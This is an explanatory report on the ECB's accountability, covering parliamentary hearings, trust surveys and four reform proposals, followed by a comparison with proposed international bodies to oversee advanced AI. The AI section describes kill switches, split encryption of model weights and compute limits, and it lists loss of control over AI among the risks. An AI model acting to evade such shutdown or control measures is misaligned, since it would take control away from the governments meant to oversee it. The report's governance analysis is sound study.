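In a study for the ECB, Dreher and colleagues used a large language model to separate and classify the questions in the transcripts of 100 quarterly hearings from 1999 to 2024. In the 2019–24 term, about 70 per cent of questions concerned monetary policy, the economic situation or economic governance, a greater concentration than in earlier terms. The share on monetary policy peaked at around 40 per cent in June 2022, when inflation was high and the bank was about to raise rates. Members therefore react to events, but they can also be distracted. At a session on the digital euro in September 2022, every question was about the bank's choice of Amazon to help build a prototype.

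A question can be about monetary policy without examining anything the bank has done, as when a member says that high rates are ruining homeowners and asks whether the president agrees. *Parliamentary Oversight of European Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision* (2024) therefore coded each question by type as well as topic. It covered 976 questions from the monetary policy hearings of 2014 to 2021, along with questions from the hearings on banking supervision. Members could challenge the bank's decisions in public, but they often used their time to state political positions, some of which had little to do with the ECB.

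Critics often compare the hearings unfavourably with those that the US Congress holds with the Federal Reserve. Akbik's *Is the grass really greener on the other side?* set out to test this view by comparing the questions put to both central banks during the pandemic. But legislators' power to change the law matters as well as the quality of their questions. A central banker may worry more about a dull question from a senator, who can help rewrite the Federal Reserve Act, than about a sharp one from a member of the European Parliament, who cannot change the treaty.

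The changes that Dreher and colleagues credit to the Parliament concern what the bank publishes, such as the written responses, fuller accounts of monetary policy meetings, and a passage on the secondary objectives in the 2023 annual report. These are real gains, and some of them help critics in every country, but they have not changed the bank's decisions.

### Who trusts the bank

Surveys measure public trust in the ECB, which is different from authorisation. Roth and Jonung (2019), in *Public support for the euro and trust in the ECB*, found that trust in the bank fell sharply during the debt crisis while support for the euro dipped only slightly. By 2019 trust had partly recovered but was still below its pre-crisis level. They identify unemployment as the main factor. *The diverging effect of austerity policies on trust*, which uses surveys from 19 euro countries, instead attributes the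 gap between trust in the bank and support for the euro to the bank's role in the troika. In this account, unpopular budget cuts drew the ECB into politics, while people still saw the euro as an everyday object. The two explanations are hard to separate because the countries with the strictest programmes also had some of the highest unemployment.

In the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), 53 per cent of people in the euro area tended to trust the ECB, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and 37 per cent tended not to. The survey ran from 12 March to 5 April and included 26,415 interviews across the EU. The table gives the results for ten euro countries.

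| Country | Trust the ECB | Do not trust the ECB | Trust the European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 80% | 14% | 78% |
| Finland | 79% | 12% | 69% |
| Netherlands | 74% | 22% | 66% |
| Ireland | 61% | 25% | 65% |
| Germany | 60% | 31% | 58% |
| Italy | 51% | 45% | 54% |
| France | 44% | 38% | 44% |
| Spain | 44% | 45% | 49% |
| Cyprus | 43% | 45% | 55% |
| Greece | 26% | 68% | 42% |
| Euro area | 53% | 37% | 54% |

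Portugal and Ireland both had rescue programmes, yet trust in the ECB is now higher in Portugal than in any other euro country, and well above average in Ireland. The figures therefore do not show that rescue programmes in general destroyed trust. Comparing the first and last columns helps to separate opinions of the ECB from opinions of the EU in general. The bank scores 16 points below the European Parliament in Greece and 12 points below it in Cyprus, the two largest such gaps in the euro area. In both countries, the ECB publicly limited emergency lending during negotiations over a rescue. Memories of those weeks may well still affect trust in the bank, though two countries are too few to prove a cause.

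Germans trust the bank more than the euro area average, although German complainants brought the best-known cases against it. The cases are therefore harder to present as an expression of general German discontent, but the complainants' legal claim is no weaker, since the German court protects each voter's rights whatever the majority thinks. French trust in the bank rose by nine points in six months, but trust in the European Parliament rose by eight, so the ECB probably did little to cause the rise. The survey also ended months before the argument over cancelling French debt.

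### Four proposals for reform

Most reformers want elected institutions to make some of the choices the ECB now makes for itself. Their proposals differ in how much they would change and how hard they would be to adopt.

| Proposal | Treaty change needed? | A dispute it could have changed | A dispute it would have left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly ranking of secondary objectives | No, if the ranking is advisory | Climate measures | Letters to Ireland and Italy |
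| Parliament's consent to board appointments | Yes | Choice of Lagarde's successor | Latvia's suspension of its governor |
| Limits and expiry dates for bond purchases | No | PSPP | Freeze on Greek emergency loans |
| Mandate in ordinary EU law | Yes | PSPP | Latvia's suspension of its governor |

### A yearly ranking of secondary objectives

De Boer and van 't Klooster want the Parliament and the Council to rank the secondary objectives, which the treaty does not rank. *The ECB needs political guidance on secondary objectives*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, suggests that the Parliament could vote for three top objectives in its annual resolution and use the quarterly hearings to check on progress. It also calls for a formal procedure involving the Council.

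Suppose the Governing Council wants to raise inflation by offering banks cheap loans. It could give the best terms to banks that finance home insulation or to banks that lend to small firms, and it expects both options to raise inflation equally. If the elected institutions had ranked the environment above employment, the Council would choose insulation. But if only the loans to small firms would bring inflation back to 2 per cent, the Council would choose those regardless of the ranking, because price stability takes priority.

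A ranking of the ECB's secondary objectives would have been most useful for its corporate bond purchases. If the ranking had put the environment first, the bank could have tilted its holdings towards greener companies without having to argue that this helped to control prices. A different ranking would have given the bank a reason to stop the tilting. A ranking would not have affected the demands on Ireland and Italy, because the bank did not base them on its secondary objectives.

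The PSPP is a harder case because a list of three objectives barely covers the side effects that the German judges wanted the bank to weigh. In a 2022 study for the Greens/EFA group in the Parliament, van 't Klooster and Seraina Grünewald go further and propose political guidance on side effects where the mandate is unclear. Such guidance would have given the bank something to cite in 2020, but it might not have satisfied judges who believe that EU power gets its legitimacy mainly from national parliaments.

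One objection is that a ranking is an instruction, which Article 130 forbids. Van 't Klooster and de Boer reply that this kind of coordination is compatible with independence. Their position is convincing as long as the bank may depart from the ranking and explain why, because Article 127 already obliges it to support policies that other institutions make. A more practical objection is that majorities change, and a Parliament that put growth first in a recession might really be asking for lower interest rates. The bank could refuse, but it would have to do so publicly every year.

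The Parliament has already tried a mild version. According to the Amsterdam Centre for European Studies (ACES 2023), it adopted de Boer and van 't Klooster's approach in its resolution of 16 February 2023. The ECB responded by explaining in its next annual report how the secondary objectives relate to price stability. Advice without consequences seems to improve the bank's reporting but not change its decisions.

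### A veto over appointments

The Parliament holds a hearing with each candidate for the Executive Board but can give only a non-binding opinion. In 2012 it voted 325 to 300 against Yves Mersch of Luxembourg because the board would have had no women, but EU leaders appointed him a month later. With a right of consent, the Parliament could have blocked the appointment.

Such a right would also have made the timing of Lagarde's departure less important. Voters elected the present Parliament in 2024, and it sits until 2029, so its approval of a new president would not depend on who wins the French election. It might well have approved Pablo Hernández de Cos anyway. The reform would not affect the 21 governors, who hold most of the seats on the Governing Council, and it would not have helped a governor suspended by his own state.

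Defenders of the present system can object that consent votes would turn candidates into party nominees. A candidate who needs a majority might promise low interest rates or more climate measures, and parties might trade the post for something unrelated. The single eight-year term limits the damage, because nobody can punish a board member who later breaks such a promise. The EU also accepts this risk for another important post at the bank, the chair of banking supervision, whose appointment the Parliament can veto.

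Requiring the European Parliament's consent to Executive Board appointments would mean changing Article 283 and the Statute, which all 27 states would have to agree to. Without a treaty change, EU leaders could promise to withdraw any candidate the Parliament rejects, but their successors could abandon the promise.

### Limits on bond purchases

Garicano, who wrote *Crisis Cycle* (2025) with the economists John Cochrane and Klaus Masuch, addressed his proposals for a balance sheet cap and expiry dates to the Federal Reserve, but he based them on lessons from Europe. The EU could adopt such limits without revising the treaties by amending Article 18 of the Statute.

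A rule could let the ECB start a purchase programme at once but end it after 12 months unless the Parliament and the Council renewed it. Under such a rule, the bank would have bought about €720 billion of bonds under its wider asset purchase programme before the first vote, in March 2016. Elected politicians would have debated the effects on savers, house prices and public debt four years before the German judges complained that nobody had weighed them. If they had renewed the programme, the bank could have pointed to a recent democratic decision.

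If they had refused, the ECB would have lost its main tool while inflation was far below its target, but it would still have had a treaty duty to keep prices stable. The ministers in the Council also represent the governments that benefit from the purchases, so they might renew a programme to keep their borrowing cheap long after it was needed for price stability. A vote meant to restrain the bank could then produce the fiscal dominance that Garicano fears.

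Caps create a different problem for programmes meant to stop a panic. If investors want to sell €300 billion of Italian bonds and the ECB may buy only €100 billion, each investor has a reason to sell before the cap is reached, so the cap can speed up the run. OMT calmed the market without a single purchase, partly because the bank had set no limit. An exception for crises would avoid this problem, but the ECB would probably decide when the exception applied.

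Garicano also acknowledges that emergency tools remain in use because the political system has no other way to absorb losses. By his count, the EU authority for failing banks wound up or restructured two banks between 2014 and 2025, while national governments rescued 23. He blames this partly on Germany, where elected politicians chair 82 per cent of the boards of 359 local savings banks and have resisted common deposit insurance. If the ECB were limited and no other institution were given the money to act, no one could respond to the next crisis in time. Schnabel relies instead on central banks' commitment to stay within their mandates, and Garicano asks in reply who enforces the limits.

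### A mandate in ordinary EU law

The most ambitious reform would move the ECB's objectives out of the treaties and into a law that the Parliament and the Council could amend. In the Council, an amendment would need the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the legislature then left the mandate unchanged, one could reasonably infer that it accepted the mandate, as one can when Congress leaves the Federal Reserve's mandate unchanged.

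This would answer the German judges' central argument for strict review, that no parliament can correct the bank. After the *Weiss* ruling, the legislature could have stated which side effects the ECB must consider, or declared that large bond purchases were part of its job. The German court might still have objected, but it could no longer have said that the bank was deciding the extent of its own powers. Even if the ban on monetary financing had also moved into ordinary law, Mélenchon would have needed a majority in the Parliament and allies governing most of Europe to change it.

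*The European Economic Constitution after the PSPP Judgment* (2020) also concludes that the ECB's legitimacy and independence "require serious reconsideration". The article argues that if the bank has to weigh pensions, property prices and public debt, it is doing work that the original case for independence never covered. It does not follow that every part of the bank's mandate should be easy to change.

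Defenders of the treaty fear that indebted governments would use the new power to allow more inflation. A fixed-rate debt of €100 is worth about €82 in today's money after ten years of 2 per cent inflation, and about €68 after ten years at 4 per cent. Once investors expected this, they would demand higher rates on new loans, but the governments would already have gained on the old ones. The Bundesbank's record, however, suggests that a central bank can stay independent without a treaty if the public strongly supports stable money. The EU has no single public of that kind, and trust in the ECB ranges from 26 to 80 per cent.

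A more limited reform would keep independence and the ban on monetary financing in the treaties but let the legislature set the inflation target. The British government sets the target for the Bank of England, which then chooses interest rates itself. The ECB would no longer define the standard by which others judge it, while governments would still have no say over particular interest rates or asset purchases. Governments could raise the target when their debts became heavy, but they would have to do so openly and with a large majority.

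Either version would first need an ordinary treaty revision, which any one member state could block. Moving the whole mandate into ordinary EU law would also allow that law to weaken the bank's commitment to price stability, so Germany would probably have to amend Article 88 of its constitution before ratifying the change. That amendment would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers of its parliament.

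## Proposals for an international AI oversight body, compared with the ECB

The ECB can act against the wishes of a powerful member state. In November 2026 the British government and the United Nations each called for international oversight of artificial intelligence (AI). A body with real power over the most advanced AI systems would need some of the ECB's protection from member states.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI does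 good and stays out of the wrong hands. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

The announcement does not name an oversight body and leaves membership, voting and enforcement undecided. Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski warns in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. A week before Burnham spoke, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree by 2027 on a framework for AI risks with "independent, credible oversight" (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

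### A US-led project, a US–China treaty and a private foundation

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan for a joint government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The project would police AI as well as develop it, because members would promise not to train the largest models elsewhere without its approval.

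The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow shares of equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Forethought's proposal reserves 10 per cent for all countries that respect the limits on training and leaves the remaining 23 per cent for sale to later members. These could include companies, which would get no votes.

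The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is to give other countries real influence over a fairly small number of decisions, which makes the plan more feasible. These decisions include which company builds the AGI, what limits govern its behaviour, when to deploy it, whom to exclude and how to amend the treaty. Each requires two thirds of the votes and, in the main text, the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the requirement for the founders' agreement.

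That omission could let the United States amend the treaty by itself. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. That would be enough if the two-thirds rule counts only votes that countries can cast. With the founders' condition, the United States would still need five of the other eight. Forethought calls the plan work in progress and does not currently intend to develop it further.

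Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop the most advanced AI rather than build it jointly. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A technical body under a Director-General would monitor compliance and adjust the limits.

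An Executive Council sits above the technical body. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its members are the United States and China, initially and "perhaps ultimately". The Council acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the Director-General can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

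*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much smaller body, a private foundation with five to seven members. AI companies and others would publicly explain who inside their organisation can stop a dangerous system, who outside checks its decisions, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. The foundation would judge whether each answer contained a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone had used or tested, or an admission that nobody had.

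The foundation could publish its verdicts but could not stop anything. A separate supervisor inside each company, working under a contract, would have the power to do that. One of the rules suggested for the supervisor would let the foundation extend an emergency stop, which fits poorly with the foundation's supposed lack of that power.

None of these designs draws on central bank independence, so the comparisons with the ECB are this report's own. Forethought bases its design on Intelsat, and Scher and colleagues draw mostly on arms control treaties. Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest, because they use bank supervision as a model and cite the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on common standards. But a bank supervisor mainly needs independence from the banks it supervises, whereas the EU treaties protect the ECB from governments.

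### Who controls each body

| Question | ECB | Intelsat for AGI | US–China treaty | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can instruct it? | Nobody | The United States, on most matters | The United States and China together; either can veto | Nobody |
| Who can remove its head? | Court of Justice, if the bank's own bodies ask | No head named | The United States and China together | A majority of the other members |
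| Who can change its founding rules? | Mostly all 27 EU states, unanimously | Two thirds of votes, perhaps also of founders | The United States and China together | Not specified |
| Who reviews whether it exceeds its powers? | Court of Justice, though the German court claims a say | No court named | The United States and China | No outside reviewer named |
| What if a powerful member refuses to comply? | Lawsuits and fines | Kill switches and divided control of the AI model | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Publicity; for companies, contract terms |

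On paper, the foundation is the most like the ECB. Its members serve fixed three-year terms, no company or fund under review has a seat, and no contributor may supply more than 20 per cent of the budget. But a majority could expel a dissenting colleague without going to court, which is impossible at the ECB. The foundation would also need a home country, whose parliament could change the law it operates under. The candidates are Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands.

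The Director-General in the US–China treaty has much weaker protection. The term is four years and renewable once, so a Director-General who wants a second term has to please both governments. Neither government can dismiss the Director-General alone, but each has little need to, because it can veto any decision it dislikes.

Other countries could join Forethought's treaty and suggest amendments, but an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees. A parliament that ratified the treaty could therefore later face obligations it never voted on. The German Constitutional Court would probably object to German membership on such terms, given the reasoning in its 1993 judgment. The ECB's rules have the opposite problem, since a single EU state can block most changes. Forethought's treaty is also interim and lasts until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes sooner,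 whereas the ECB's treaty protection has no end date.

### If a national court orders its government to stop cooperating

Suppose Germany joins the AGI project, and the German Constitutional Court finds that the project approved a new model without properly weighing the harm to workers. The court gives the government three months to obtain a reasoned assessment or withdraw, much as it did with the Bundesbank in 2020.

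The project could probably continue without Germany, which has about 1.9 per cent of the equity if the eight smaller founders share their 15 per cent equally. The remaining founders would hold 65.1 per cent, just short of two thirds, so they might need votes from a few later members to deploy the model. The bond purchases of 2020, by contrast, relied on the Bundesbank for the largest national share.

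Forethought's proposal would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres, but it does not specify how many leaders must agree. If one is enough, a German court could in effect order the German government to shut down data centres in the United States.

An American court order would be far more serious, because the United States would host half the computing power and control most decisions. American courts have also been reluctant to enforce international rulings. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice without legislation from Congress. The AGI project would have no court of its own to issue a competing judgment.

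Forethought would guard against American defection with physical controls rather than legal ones. Besides the kill switches, it would, if technically feasible, encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and give each of the nine founders a part. Nobody could use the model unless six founders agreed. This arrangement would do little to stop an American company from training a new model with what its engineers had learned, although the treaty would forbid that.

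Under the US–China treaty, an American refusal would leave the Executive Council unable to act. American inspectors would stop approving training runs, which is fairly safe, but inspections of suspicious sites would also stop because they need the consent of both countries. The Council could not formally find the United States in breach either, since that also requires consensus. China could still act alone if it had credible evidence that the Americans were developing superintelligence. The treaty allows cyberattacks and even military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. A legal dispute like the one in 2020, which required some paperwork from the Eurosystem, could therefore become a security crisis.

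The private foundation would be harder to disrupt in this way because it does not depend on governments to carry out its decisions. If a court forbade a company to hand over documents, the foundation would publish that the company had not answered adequately. The contract for the supervisor is more fragile. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that it "binds least when it matters most", because a company that faces an expensive stop can withdraw or move the work abroad.

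An international AI oversight body would find it harder than the ECB did to settle a legitimacy dispute by disclosing its reasons. The documents that best justified a decision might also help someone steal or copy a dangerous model, so judges would more often have to accept the decision without seeing the evidence.

### What EU members already shared

When the ECB opened in 1998, the Court of Justice had been interpreting a common body of law for more than four decades, and voters had elected the European Parliament directly since 1979. The German government had good reason to assure the Commission in 2021 that it accepted EU law, since it also relied on that law for trade, travel and much else. A country that broke a separate AI treaty would have less to lose. Forethought proposes shutting such countries out of AI-related trade so that they would have more to lose.

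Members of an AI body would also have very unequal power over the technology. Germany, the euro area's largest economy, cannot run a common currency by itself, whereas the United States could develop advanced AI alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of those from China, the closest competitor.

A state with that advantage can more easily leave. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how the international network of AI safety institutes, set up in 2024, weakened as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. The network was much looser than a treaty, so its decline is only weak evidence about how a treaty would fare.

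Giving the strongest states more votes makes them more likely to join but leaves the body less protected from them. Requiring consensus does not solve this problem, since *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that the consensus rules of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred cautious estimates of the risks. Workshop participants thought an AI assessment body would face a similar difficulty, because it would need protection from states and companies without losing the legitimacy that broad participation brings.

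### A changing task and no inflation rate

The ECB can keep the same objective for decades, whereas limits on AI training become outdated quickly. As algorithms improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same number of operations. A limit of 10²⁴ operations that seems strict today might permit a dangerous model in a few years. An AI body would therefore need the power to change the training limits itself, without waiting for a treaty revision each time. But these wider powers would also give national courts more reason to examine whether it had exceeded them.

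The ECB's critics can compare published inflation figures with its 2 per cent target. Governments have no comparable measure of whether AI is safe enough, and they may not want protection from the same thing. Finke lists loss of control over AI, military instability, engineered pandemics and unemployment among the risks that might lead them to sign a treaty. An easily checked condition for relaxing the treaty's limits may not measure the danger well, while a more accurate one may be hard to verify. Finke examined earlier agreements on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and none specified when the whole treaty should end because it had achieved its purpose.

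Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Like the ECB, this organisation would set its own target, but it would probably also have to judge the results. States might see this as a threat to their sovereignty, so Finke expects them to insist on a right to withdraw and suggests four months' notice, a third of what Scher and colleagues require.

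Disagreement about AI's dangers also weakens the common comparison between an AI oversight body and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), critics object that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, that companies play a larger part in it than in nuclear technology, and that there is no consensus on its risks like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

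An AI body could count illegal training runs, but that would measure compliance rather than safety. If no disaster occurred, its supporters could credit its limits on training, while a government that wanted to leave could argue that the danger had never been serious. The ECB's defenders can at least compare inflation under independent and politically controlled central banks, but nobody could make a similar comparison for a body meant to prevent something that has never happened.
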